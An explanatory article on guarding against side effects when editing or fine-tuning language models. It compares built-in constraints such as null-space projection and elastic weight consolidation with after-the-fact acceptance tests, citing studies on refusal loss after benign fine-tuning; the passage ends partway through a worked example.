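# Building constraints into model modification versus filtering changes after the fact

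## Changing a trained model and the two ways to guard against side effects

Developers regularly change trained AI models to correct an outdated fact, remove an unsafe habit or teach a new task, rather than train replacements from scratch, which is slow and expensive. A change aimed at one behaviour can damage others, so developers use two families of safeguards against this. A built-in constraint limits the change while an algorithm computes it. With an acceptance test, the algorithm changes the model freely, and the developers then test the result and either deploy or discard it.

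### Weights, fact edits and fine-tuning

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights. The *Glossary* of NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, defines these as numerical parameters inside a model that help determine its output for a given input. Large models have billions of them, mostly in matrices, which are tables of numbers that multiply the signals passing through the network. An update is any change to a trained model's weights. A side effect is a change in behaviour that the update's makers did not intend.

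A fact edit is a very small update. GPT models complete the phrase "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, showed how to turn the answer into "Paris" by changing a single matrix $W$. They treat this matrix as a lookup table. A vector $k$ that stands for a subject (the key) goes in, and a vector $v$ that carries stored information about the subject (the value) comes out. To store a new value $v_*$ for the key $k_*$, they replace $W$ with

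$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}.$$

Here $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia, and $\Lambda$ is a vector proportional to the gap between the new value and the old one. After the edit, $k_*$ produces exactly $v_*$. The output for any other key $k$ shifts by $\Lambda$ times the number $(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k$. The formula keeps these shifts as small as possible overall but does not make them all zero, so even editing one fact can disturb others. Meng and colleagues therefore also scored "specificity", the edited model's accuracy on an unrelated fact.

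Many edits in a row can seriously damage a model. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) applied 20,877 fact edits one after another and tracked the model's scores on general language tasks. With four earlier editing methods, those scores fell to near zero, typically within the first 4,000 edits.

Fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on new examples, is usually a much broader update than a fact edit. An algorithm adjusts the weights in many small steps to lower the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the examples. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) uses fewer computing resources by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small set of additional ones. In either case, the developer chooses the examples and the algorithm determines which weights change, whereas in a fact edit the developer picks both the matrix and the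 association to rewrite.

### How harmless maths data can weaken refusals

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight chat models on five ordinary datasets, including GSM8K, a collection of maths word problems. Before the maths training, the open model OLMo-2-13B complied with 3 of 288 harmful requests (1.0%). Afterwards it complied with 24% to 36%, depending on the random seed, which fixes chance elements of a training run. The other seven models stayed within three percentage points of their original compliance rates.

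Training on general instruction data did more damage than training on maths. When asked for instructions on robbing a bank, Llama-3.1-8B gave a plan after training on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, but still refused after the maths training.

Other experiments found the damage in different places. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, trained two small models with LoRA on only 100 GSM8K problems. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, Qwen3-1.7B's score rose from 1.24 to 3.63, while Llama-3.2-3B's hardly changed. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, found that maths training lowered refusal in four models by 0 to 5.6 points, while general instruction data lowered it by 26 to 44 points. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial damage from GSM8K in Llama-3.1-8B, although Cao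 and colleagues found that maths training did not harm the same model. Differences in training recipe and test questions may explain the conflict. Either way, a developer cannot predict the side effect from the dataset's name and has to measure it on the model in question.

Training a model on maths problems can weaken its refusals, even though nothing in the problems encourages crime. The training algorithm changes whichever weights help lower the loss on maths answers. Some of those weights also affect refusals, and the loss has no term that preserves this behaviour.

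Cao and colleagues located the change inside the models by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal signals, to separate harmful from harmless requests in each original model. They then applied the probe, unchanged, to all 138 fine-tuned versions. At the last word of the request, it still separated the two kinds almost perfectly in every version. At the point just before the answer begins, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation, against 87% in the others. OLMo after maths training kept 20% to 23%, the least of any LoRA run. So the information that a request is harmful survives, but the step from there to a refusal weakens. This fits how fine-tuning works, since every example trains the model on how to begin an answer. The finding is a correlation, and Cao and colleagues make no causal claim.

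Springer and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. Safety seems to depend on a small number of the billions of directions in which weights can move, so a random update would almost never disturb it. But training updates are not random, and they prove that, under certain conditions, a run that starts out harmlessly will curve towards the sensitive directions. They assume in their main presentation that the original model already meets its safety aims exactly, though they say weaker conditions suffice. Their practical measure of overlap with the sensitive directions distinguished most dangerous datasets from benign ones under full fine-tuning, but gave no clear signal under LoRA. The theory is therefore at best a suggestive explanation of the OLMo result, which came from LoRA.

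Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities through later training. Michael McCloskey and N. J. Cohen described it in 1989 as "catastrophic interference" in neural networks that learned one task after another. For *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), researchers trained models on an artificial grammar, deleted some of its rules and fine-tuned the models on what remained. The old behaviour disappeared quickly, but the underlying ability decayed only after much longer training, so the word "forgetting" can mislead. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that one model adapted to science questions learned the task faster and forgot more with supervised fine-tuning, which imitates given answers, than with reinforcement learning, which rewards good ones.

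### One limit, enforced during the search or checked at the end

Both families of safeguards address the same problem. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, state it for model editing, and the formula fits fine-tuning equally well:

$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{new}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d\big(L_{\text{old}}(\theta),\,L_{\text{old}}(\theta_0)\big)\le\varepsilon$$

Here $\theta_0$ denotes the original weights and $\theta$ the new ones. $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the new task, and $L_{\text{old}}$ is the loss on a reference set of examples of what the model should still do well. The function $d$ measures how much the old loss has changed, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the developer will tolerate. In the maths example, $L_{\text{new}}$ would be the loss on GSM8K, and the reference set would contain harmful requests with proper refusals.

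The reference set is a measurable proxy for all the behaviour the developer cares about. The choice of $d$ also matters, because if $d$ compares average losses, an improvement on some examples can hide damage on others. Springer and colleagues discuss a stricter constraint that limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence measures how far the probabilities of the model's answers have moved, and movements in opposite directions do not cancel.

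A built-in constraint enforces the bound during the search for $\theta$, and it can be hard or soft. A hard constraint forbids certain changes entirely. For example, null-space projection removes the part of each step that would change a layer's output on reference inputs. A soft constraint adds a penalty to the loss, so the algorithm minimises $L_{\text{new}} + \lambda d$. A larger $\lambda$ protects old behaviour more strongly, but a large enough gain on the new task can still outweigh the penalty. Elastic weight consolidation, a well-known penalty, penalises changes more heavily for weights that mattered more to earlier tasks.

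In practice, most constraints enforce an approximation of the bound. The reference set is usually far larger than the set of edits, and measuring the old loss on all of it at every step would take too much computation. Ikram and colleagues therefore estimate once, around the original weights, which directions of change would hurt the old behaviour, and keep later edits away from them. Once that estimate is stored, 3,000 edits take six minutes on one graphics processor. If the estimate is inaccurate, though, edits can still hurt the old behaviour.

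With an acceptance test, the algorithm minimises $L_{\text{new}}$ alone to produce a candidate model, $\theta_1$. The developers measure $d$ between the candidate and the incumbent, $\theta_0$, which is the model now in use. They deploy the candidate if $d$ is at most $\varepsilon$. Otherwise they keep the incumbent. SafeTune, a software library built by Seth and colleagues, includes a gate of this kind, which releases a model only after it meets set safety thresholds. Because these measurements use a limited number of test questions, the decision also needs a statistical rule.

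Suppose a developer had tolerated a rise of up to five points in harmful compliance. By Cao and colleagues' figures, the test would have rejected all three maths-trained versions of OLMo and passed those of the other seven models. Rejection protects users but leaves the developer with a model that is no better at maths. A constrained search might have found weights that improve the maths and keep the refusals, if such weights exist. The test's advantage is that it measures the finished model directly, so its result includes any damage that an approximation missed.

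### Repair and data filtering

Post-hoc repair alters a model's finished weights to restore lost behaviour. People easily confuse it with an acceptance test because both come after training, but a repair doesn't determine whether the model is deployed. It also doesn't limit the original update. One common method subtracts the weights of a base model from those of a safety-trained version and adds a fraction of the difference to the damaged model. Seth and colleagues class repair separately from constrained fine-tuning because the two have different requirements. Constrained fine-tuning needs the training data and a new run of several hours, whereas a repair of this kind needs only the finished model and reference models, and takes seconds.

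A repair is itself an update, with side effects of its own. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors, and its refusals on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. A carefully adjusted repair raised them to 72.0% and left medical accuracy about the same. At full strength, a similar repair lowered refusals to 13.5% and severely reduced medical accuracy. A repair can also raise refusals above the original model's level. After maths training, Llama-3.1-8B had an average refusal score of 0.775, and a repair raised it to 0.967, compared with 0.803 for the original model. The increase may be welcome, but it is a new behaviour, and readers can't tell from the score alone whether the model now also refuses reasonable requests.

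Some damage is easier to prevent than to repair. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces forgetting largely to the part of the network that turns internal signals into words, specifically words that rarely appear in the new data. A small adjustment to the training algorithm prevented 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of eight settings, while editing the affected weights afterwards recovered less than 5%. Repair can still work in other cases, as Seth and colleagues showed.

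Filtering the training data acts earlier still, by removing risky examples before the update begins. Springer and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples raised Llama-3.2-3B's harmfulness score from 1.11 to 1.76, while 100 Alpaca examples selected for their similarity to harmful data, as measured by their effect on the weights, raised it to 3.70. Removing such examples should help, but the maths problems that damaged Qwen3-1.7B were a random sample with nothing obviously harmful to remove, and Springer and colleagues doubt that better filtering can solve the problem.

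### What to ask of a safeguard

For any safeguard it helps to ask which behaviours it covers, on which inputs, and what happens when it is wrong.

A finance example from Seth and colleagues shows why the coverage of an acceptance test matters. They fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell from 91.5% to 87.5%, a drop small enough to pass a lenient test. On prompts designed to elicit unfair lending, refusals fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of responses that justified a decision by traits such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. The original model already handled these prompts poorly, and the general test gave little sign that the update had made it worse.

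A model's score for the same behaviour can depend on which prompts are used to test it. One medically trained version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.795 for refusals on HarmBench but 0.221 on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests. A developer who tested only on HarmBench would have reached the opposite conclusion from one who tested only on AdvBench.

Errors also have different consequences in the two approaches. A constraint that is too tight blocks useful updates, and one that protects the wrong thing lets damage through undetected. Ikram and colleagues warn that edits can appear to succeed while the model's general abilities decline. When a test wrongly rejects a candidate, the work of training it is wasted. If the test wrongly accepts one, a damaged model goes into use with a record of having passed.

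Supporters of built-in constraints argue that preventing damage during the search is better than discarding damaged models afterwards. Supporters of acceptance tests argue that a check can be trusted only if it is not used in training and measures the finished model. Those who favor combining the two argue that a constraint produces better candidates and a separate test catches what the constraint missed.

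Supporters of the two approaches disagree about which leaves fewer side effects for the same gain on the new task. They also disagree about which holds up better when users' inputs differ from those the developers prepared for, or when the model changes again. Finally, they disagree about whether a constraint or a test is more likely to let failures through unnoticed.

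## Hard constraints by null-space projection

The best argument for a hard constraint is that if an update cannot change a protected behaviour, developers don't need to test for that change. An acceptance test checks only a sample of the finished model's behaviour, so it can miss damage outside that sample. Null-space projection removes each update's effect on a set of protected inputs, and it comes with a proof that covers every input that meets its conditions, however large the update.

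Fang and colleagues applied the idea to fact editing in *AlphaEdit* (2024). NUS Computing's *Up-to-date AI Without the Side Effects* reports that the work won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICLR 2025 and that the fix might need only one line of code.

### How AlphaEdit computes an edit

Like the Space Needle edit, AlphaEdit changes a matrix $W$ in a feed-forward layer, which processes the signal at each word separately. $W$ acts as a lookup table that turns a subject's key $k$ into a value $v = Wk$. The layer computes the key from the incoming signal using an earlier matrix and a simple function. AlphaEdit adds a matrix $\Delta$ to $W$.

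MEMIT, an earlier method by Meng and colleagues for editing many facts at once, protects old facts by penalizing changes to their values. AlphaEdit forbids those changes. It first runs facts from Wikipedia, typically 100,000, through the model and records their keys as the columns of a matrix $K_0$. The values these keys produce form the matrix $V_0 = WK_0$.

The next step finds directions that the protected keys do not use. $K_0$ has far more columns than rows, so the algorithm works with the smaller square matrix $K_0K_0^{\top}$ and decomposes it:

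$$K_0K_0^{\top} = U\Sigma U^{\top}$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions (eigenvectors). Each one has a number in $\Sigma$ (its eigenvalue), which is the sum of the squared components of all protected keys along that direction. Where the eigenvalue is zero, no protected key has any component. These unused directions span the null space. AlphaEdit collects them in a matrix $U_0$ and builds the projector

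$$P = U_0U_0^{\top}.$$

Multiplying a vector by $P$ keeps the part that lies in the null space and deletes the rest, so $PK_0 = 0$.

The last step solves for an update of the form $\tilde\Delta P$. Let $K_1$ and $V_1$ hold the keys and target values of the new facts, and $K_p$ the keys of facts that the developer edited earlier. The algorithm minimises

$$\|(W+\tilde\Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\tilde\Delta P K_p\|^2 + \lambda\|\tilde\Delta P\|^2 .$$

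The first term fits the new facts and the second protects earlier edits. The third is a size penalty, which keeps the whole update small. A single formula gives the solution:

$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top}P\,\big(K_pK_p^{\top}P + K_1K_1^{\top}P + \lambda I\big)^{-1}, \qquad R = V_1 - WK_1$$

Here $R$ is the gap between the values the developer wants and the values $W$ now produces, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged.

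The proof of protection takes one line. Because $PK_0 = 0$,

$$(W+\tilde\Delta P)K_0 = WK_0 + \tilde\Delta(PK_0) = V_0 .$$

The formula for $\Delta$ has the required form. With $A = K_pK_p^{\top}+K_1K_1^{\top}$, the identity $P(AP+\lambda I)^{-1} = (PA+\lambda I)^{-1}P$ moves the projector to the right-hand end, where it maps every protected key to zero.

The guarantee covers the sampled keys and any weighted sum of them. It also holds after many edits, because if each edit adds nothing to the protected outputs, neither does their total. It extends across layers as well, because if an edited layer gives exactly its old output at every word of a prompt, the next layer receives exactly its old input, and the same reasoning applies there.

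### The same projection in reinforcement learning

Safety training can lower a model's scores in maths or coding, a loss researchers call the alignment tax. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) use a null space to avoid this loss. They run general reasoning data through the original model, record the inputs to each weight matrix and build a projector from them, as AlphaEdit does. During reinforcement learning on safety data, they multiply each gradient (the direction in which training would move the weights) by that projector, so that a step along the result leaves the matrix's output on the recorded inputs unchanged.

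Niu and colleagues prove that their projection does not turn a useful step into a harmful one. The inner product of the original gradient and its projected version equals the squared length of the projected version, which is never negative, so a small enough step cannot worsen the safety objective. The step may achieve nothing, though, if the whole gradient lies in protected directions. They also drop the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, because that model is unsafe and the penalty would pull training back towards it.

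On Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the method beat existing methods across seven safety benchmarks and lost almost no performance on seven general benchmarks. It needed only 40% of the safety examples in the public dataset PKU-SafeRLHF and no added general training data.

The proof relies on conditions that may not hold in practice. It assumes plain gradient descent, but common training algorithms rescale the step for each weight separately, which can move an update back into protected directions unless the projection is applied after the rescaling. The projector is also computed at the start of the run, and Springer and colleagues' argument about curving training paths gives reason to doubt that a fixed projector is enough. Eigenvalues are also rarely exactly zero, so Niu and colleagues treat every direction with an eigenvalue up to 0.0005 as unused.

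### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose keys have two entries and the layer's output is a single number. The protected key is $(1, 0)$, so the null space is the second axis, and $P$ sets the first entry of any vector to zero. An edit with key $(0.6, 0.8)$ needs to change the output by $r$. Without a size penalty, the smallest projected update is $r(0, 1.25)$. It changes the output for the edit key by $1.25 \times 0.8 \times r = r$ and leaves the output for the protected key unchanged.

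An input that the developer did not sample might have the key $(0.9, 0.436)$. This key points in roughly the same direction as the protected key, but the update still shifts the input's output by $0.436 \times 1.25 \times r = 0.545r$. The table compares this shift with the one caused by the smallest update that makes the same edit without projection, and repeats the comparison for an edit key much closer to the protected one.

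| Edit key | Method | Update | Shift at protected key | Shift at unsampled key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | No projection | r(0.6, 0.8) | 0.60r | 0.89r |
| (0.6, 0.8) | Projection | r(0, 1.25) | 0 | 0.545r |
| (0.995, 0.1) | No projection | r(0.995, 0.1) | 0.995r | 0.94r |
| (0.995, 0.1) | Projection | r(0, 10) | 0 | 4.36r |

With the first edit key, projection protects the sampled input completely and reduces the damage to its unsampled neighbour. Only a tenth of the second key lies in the null space, so the update has to grow to $r(0, 10)$ to have the same effect. The protected output still doesn't move, but the unsampled one shifts by more than four times the intended change, far more than without the constraint.

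A size penalty limits this growth but weakens the edit. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the last update in the table shrinks to about $r(0, 0.91)$, and the shift at the unsampled key shrinks to about $0.40r$. The edited output then moves by only $0.09r$, so the edit mostly fails.

Real keys have thousands of entries, and a sample of 100,000 covers far more of the space than one key does here.

### Why the null space is only approximate

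A large sample can instead leave no null space. In two dimensions, two protected keys that point in different directions are enough to do this. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) notes that in real models $K_0K_0^{\top}$ usually has full rank, which means that every eigenvalue is positive and the protected keys use every direction at least slightly. A strict projector would then forbid all edits. AlphaEdit avoids this by treating eigenvalues below a cut-off of about 0.01 as zero.

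The proof no longer holds with a cut-off. If the example has a second protected key, $(1, 0.1)$, the smaller eigenvalue becomes 0.005, so a cut-off of 0.01 treats its direction as free. An edit along that direction with key $(0.6, 0.8)$ shifts the two protected outputs by about $0.065r$ each, in opposite directions. One such shift may be harmless, but the shifts from thousands of edits can add up.

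Liu and colleagues measured how far edits moved the protected values in Llama3-8B, using the quantity $\|(W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\|$. According to the proof, it should stay at zero. Over 2,000 edits it grew, and it often exceeded the figure for MEMIT, which has no projector. MEMIT's objective does, however, penalize changes to the protected values. AlphaEdit removes that penalty because an exact projector would make it zero, so when the projector is inexact, the objective no longer directly limits those changes.

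### What the projector contributes

The usual tests of fact editing give three main scores. Efficacy is the share of edits for which the model ranks the new answer above the old one. Generalisation is the same score on rephrased prompts. Specificity is the share of prompts about related facts for which the model still ranks the correct answer above the new one. For example, after the Space Needle edit, the model should still rank Seattle above Paris when asked about another Seattle landmark. Each score compares two answers, so a broken model that ranks them at random gets about 50%.

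In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) used these scores to find out which part of AlphaEdit provides the protection. They first found that the projector AlphaEdit produces for Llama-3-8B-Instruct under its default settings is close to the identity matrix. Only a few dozen directions had eigenvalues above the cut-off, so the projector removed very little from any update. When they switched off only the projector, all three scores stayed nearly the same across most of the range of penalty strengths they tried.

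The size penalty mattered much more. At a strength of $10^{-5}$, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude as editing went on, and the scores collapsed. At $10^{-3}$ and above, the updates stayed bounded. Between $10^{-3}$ and 1, the average of the three scores varied by at most 1.6 points on any of three models.

The projector may still improve specificity. On Llama, a uniform size penalty of $10^{-3}$ gave a specificity of 72.2% without projection, while AlphaEdit with the same penalty reached 75.0%. That gap is larger than the variation Yang and colleagues saw between random seeds, though each figure comes from a single run. Still, 2.8 points is a small gain for a mechanism that is supposed to provide complete protection.

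Lowering the cut-off makes the projector remove more directions. When Yang and colleagues tried this, specificity rose but efficacy and generalisation fell sharply. The directions that carry old facts also carry part of what is needed to store a new one, as with the edit key $(0.995, 0.1)$, so removing more of them protects the old facts better but obstructs the edit.

These results fit the leakage that Liu and colleagues measured, since edits can easily disturb old facts when the projector treats nearly every direction as free. The results also explain how AlphaEdit can outperform earlier methods even though its guarantee fails in practice. After about 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit had an efficacy of 99.8% and a specificity of 73.3%, compared with 48.0% and 52.5% for MEMIT. Most of that advantage seems to come from soft constraints, namely the terms that limit the size of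 updates and protect earlier edits.

### A reproduction, and what happened beyond 3,000 edits

In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) reran the method with its official code. They made 2,000 edits, in batches of 100, to each of the original paper's three models: Llama3-8B and the older GPT2-XL and GPT-J. Their main scores closely match the published ones. On CounterFact, a benchmark of deliberately false edits, Llama3-8B reached an efficacy of 99.3%, compared with the published 98.9%.

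Its specificity fell from 89.5% to 69.0%, and the original paper reports nearly the same drop, to 67.9%. So even at the scale for which Fang and colleagues presented the method, the model got many more related facts wrong after the edits. If random ranking scores about 50%, the edits removed roughly half of the model's margin over chance. Specificity fell from 78.1% to 66.1% for GPT2-XL and from 83.4% to 75.7% for GPT-J. CounterFact is a demanding test of specificity because its prompts ask about subjects closely related to the edited ones. On ZsRE, a question-answering benchmark with less closely related questions, specificity hardly changed.

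Two other scores did not reproduce. Fluency, which measures the variety of the text a model writes, was 8% to 15% below the published figures. Consistency, which measures how well that text fits the new fact, was roughly three to ten times lower. The edited models were writing incoherent text. Suresh and Hariharan found a probable fault in the code that generates text in batches. Replacing that code brought the unedited models' consistency closer to the published values, but the edited models remained incoherent. Suresh and Hariharan could not establish whether the editing or a remaining fault in the code was responsible. Either way, a model can score 99% on efficacy and still write unusable text, because efficacy only compares the probabilities of two answers.

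The method transferred unevenly to newer models. Qwen2.5-3B did best, with an efficacy of 99.8% and a small fall in specificity, from 84.0% to 80.0%. Two Llama3.2 models also had high efficacy but lost 21 to 25 points of specificity. On Gemma2-2B, efficacy reached only 45.3% and specificity fell from 86.1% to 55.2%. Suresh and Hariharan attribute this to Gemma's rescaling of the layer's output after the edited matrix, because AlphaEdit is based on the assumption that the output changes in proportion to the change in the matrix.

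Phi3-3.8B had an efficacy of 48.9% after editing, but its efficacy and specificity were both already close to 50%, or about chance, before any edit. This suggests a problem with the measurement or the model's setup, so the result is weak evidence about projection. The algorithm may also have targeted the wrong part of the model, because Phi-3 merges matrices that Llama models keep separate.

Suresh and Hariharan then went past the original limit of 3,000 edits. The table gives efficacy and specificity, in per cent, on CounterFact.

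| Model | Unedited | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 7.8 / 89.5 | 99.3 / 69.0 | 49.0 / 49.5 | 69.4 / 52.9 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 11.2 / 87.1 | 97.5 / 66.5 | 48.2 / 46.7 | 47.5 / 44.9 |
| GPT2-XL | 22.1 / 78.1 | 99.5 / 66.1 | 49.2 / 51.3 | 48.5 / 51.8 |
| GPT-J | 15.7 / 83.4 | 99.8 / 75.7 | 48.3 / 51.4 | 97.8 / 62.2 |

At 5,000 edits, every model scored about 50% on both measures, which is what random ranking would produce. GPT-J returned to 97.8% after 5,000 more edits, which is puzzling because further edits should not repair a broken model. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real. The drop may be an artefact, since Liu and colleagues found an efficacy of 95.9% for AlphaEdit on GPT-J at 5,000 edits, using a stricter score. On Llama3, the method had failed by 5,000 edits in both sets of experiments.

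General abilities declined more slowly than with earlier editing methods, but Llama3-8B still lost most of them. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits. Its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1.

Refusals also got worse. XSTest mixes requests that a model should refuse with harmless ones that sound dangerous. Llama3-8B's score held steady until about 5,000 edits, then dropped sharply to the level of the weaker models, though none of the edits concerned safety. Because the score combines both kinds of request, we can't tell from it whether the model had begun to answer harmful requests or to refuse harmless ones. The timing suggests that refusals deteriorated along with the model's other abilities. The proof covers only keys from the Wikipedia sample, and a developer who relied on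 it would have had no reason to check refusals.

### Protecting earlier edits and refreshing the projector

These failures may be specific to AlphaEdit's approximate projector, which it computes once and never updates. Several newer methods try to correct this.

AlphaEdit's objective already includes a term for the keys of past edits. Liu and colleagues call such methods history-aware and explain why they also protect general abilities. The term makes each new edit avoid directions that earlier ones have used, whereas edits with overlapping keys would otherwise keep pushing the weights in the same directions. Liu and colleagues prove that this makes the total change to the weights smaller, assuming that edits do not work against each other. In one test on Llama3, efficacy after 2,000 edits was 95.6% with the history term and zero without it.

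BetaEdit adds two corrections. It restores the penalty on changes to the protected values, to limit any changes the projector does not remove. It also recomputes the projector after every 1,000 edits and adds the keys of past edits to those it protects. Recomputing after each edit would protect more but take too much computation.

After 10,000 edits to Llama3 on CounterFact, BetaEdit had an efficacy of 73.2%, while AlphaEdit's was zero. Liu and colleagues made one edit at a time and counted an answer as correct only if the model ranked it first, so these figures are not comparable with the reproduction's. Removing either correction reduced BetaEdit's efficacy to zero and its MMLU score from 57.4% to 10%. Even the full method had clear side effects, as specificity under the stricter scoring fell from 21.8% in the unedited model to 10.2%.

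The same experiments support projection more than Yang and colleagues' do. At 5,000 edits to Llama3, a history-aware version of MEMIT with no projector kept an efficacy of 87.1% while AlphaEdit had collapsed, which supports the view that AlphaEdit's original projector contributes little. But when Liu and colleagues gave MEMIT and two similar methods a projector that also covered past edits, all three remained effective through 10,000 edits. Yang and colleagues tested only the original kind, over about 1,000 edits. A projector that also covers past edits may be worth using on long runs, even if the original is not.

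*EvoEdit* (Lyu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) updates the projector after every batch with much less computation. Instead of decomposing the whole matrix again, it finds the part of the latest edit keys that still lies in the free space and subtracts those directions from $P$. If the algorithm discards nothing, the new projector exactly protects both the original keys and those from every edit so far. In practice it ignores very small components, and Lyu and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error. They report better stability than earlier methods at up to 10,000 edits and a speed-up of as much as 3.5 times. However, each update permanently removes directions from the free space, leaving less room for later edits.

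*LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues, 2026) does not need a sample of protected keys. It uses the null space of the weight matrix itself, on the theory that training has stored the old knowledge in the weights. This avoids computing the key statistics, which took the researchers about 56 hours on one graphics processor for Llama3-8B-Instruct and has to be repeated for every new model. LOKI's average accuracy was up to 14% higher than that of existing methods.

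Projecting onto the null space of the weights no longer guarantees protection. Eskandar and colleagues prove that every direction unused by the training keys lies in that null space. Protection requires the converse, that the training keys use no direction in the null space. Their argument also assumes that the keys hardly changed during training, which they call a strong assumption.

All of these methods work best when each edit concerns a different subject. When Liu and colleagues attached edits to the last word of the prompt, often a common word such as "is", the keys overlapped so much that the models had collapsed by 2,000 edits, even with the history term. Several edits to one subject can conflict in the same way, as can long prompts that mention several subjects.

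Yang and colleagues propose dropping the projector. Their method, FisherEdit, keeps the history term and replaces the uniform size penalty with one that uses Fisher information to penalise changes to sensitive weights more heavily. In their main comparison on Llama, FisherEdit scored 75.7% on specificity, against AlphaEdit's 73.3%. Across three random seeds, the two methods were almost level on specificity, at 73.9% and 73.8%, and FisherEdit had a clearer lead in generalisation, with 92.7% against 90.2%. The soft penalty thus did at least as well as the hard constraint, and took 18 minutes to prepare instead of almost 11 hours.

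## Soft constraints by penalties and replay during fine-tuning

The argument for a soft constraint is that old and new behaviour share weights. A hard constraint either allows or forbids each direction of change, but most directions affect both behaviours at least a little, which is why a stricter projector obstructed AlphaEdit's edits. A penalty discourages each change in proportion to the damage it is likely to do, so training can still make changes that slightly harm old behaviour when they greatly improve the new task.

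Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced the best-known penalty, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They expected it to work because many settings of a large network's weights perform equally well, so one that solves the new task probably lies close to the old solution. They also found that two digit-recognition tasks whose images were scrambled very differently relied on mostly separate weights in the early layers but on the same ones near the output.

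### From a posterior to a penalty

EWC treats training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. Let $D_A$ be the old task's data and $D_B$ the new task's. Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(\theta\mid D_A,D_B)=\log p(D_B\mid\theta)+\log p(\theta\mid D_A)+\text{constant}.$$

The left side is the log of the posterior, which is the probability of each setting of the weights given both datasets. On the right, $\log p(D_B\mid\theta)$ is the negative of the new task's loss, and $\log p(\theta\mid D_A)$ contains everything the old data implies about the weights. If this last term were known exactly, an algorithm could train on the new data alone and get the same result as training on both datasets.

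No algorithm can compute that term for a large network, so EWC approximates it. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, sets out the steps. Let $\theta^*$ be the weights after training on the old task. They minimise $-\log p(\theta\mid D_A)$, so the slope there is zero, and close to $\theta^*$ the function looks like a bowl:

$$-\log p(\theta\mid D_A)\approx\tfrac12(\theta-\theta^*)^{\top}H(\theta-\theta^*)+\text{constant}$$

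The second derivatives in the matrix $H$ describe how steeply the bowl rises in each direction. If the network predicts the old data almost perfectly, $H$ is roughly $N_A F$, where $N_A$ is the number of old examples and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix.

Fisher information measures how strongly a model's predictions react to a small change in each weight. van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, gives the definition for weight $i$:

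$$F_i=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\theta^*}(y\mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial\log p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^{2}\right]_{\theta=\theta^*}$$

To estimate $F_i$, we draw an answer $y$ from the model's own predictions for an old input $x$, measure how fast the log-probability of $y$ changes as weight $i$ changes, and square the result. We then average over many inputs and answers. If $F_i$ is close to zero, a small change in weight $i$ hardly affects the predictions.

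The full matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, which means $10^{18}$ entries for a model with a billion weights. EWC keeps only the diagonal, with one value per weight, and sets all other entries to zero. It also replaces $N_A$ with an adjustable number $\lambda$. The algorithm then minimises

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2 .$$

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value, with a stiffer pull on weights that matter more. The off-diagonal entries that EWC drops describe the effect of changing two weights together. Two changes may do more harm together than separately or cancel out, and the diagonal version cannot distinguish these cases.

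The EWC penalty can also be understood more simply as an estimate of how far the model's answers to old inputs have moved, made without running the model on those inputs again. This follows because the Fisher matrix approximates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two nearby models, as *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) notes.

### A worked example with two weights

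Suppose a model has two weights, with the old task's optimum at $(0,0)$ and the new task's at $(1,1)$. The Fisher values are 9 and 0.1, so the old task depends heavily on the first weight and very little on the second. Let $\lambda=1$ and let the new task's loss be $\tfrac12[(\theta_1-1)^2+(\theta_2-1)^2]$. Each weight then settles at $1/(1+F_i)$, which is 0.1 for the first and 0.909 for the second.

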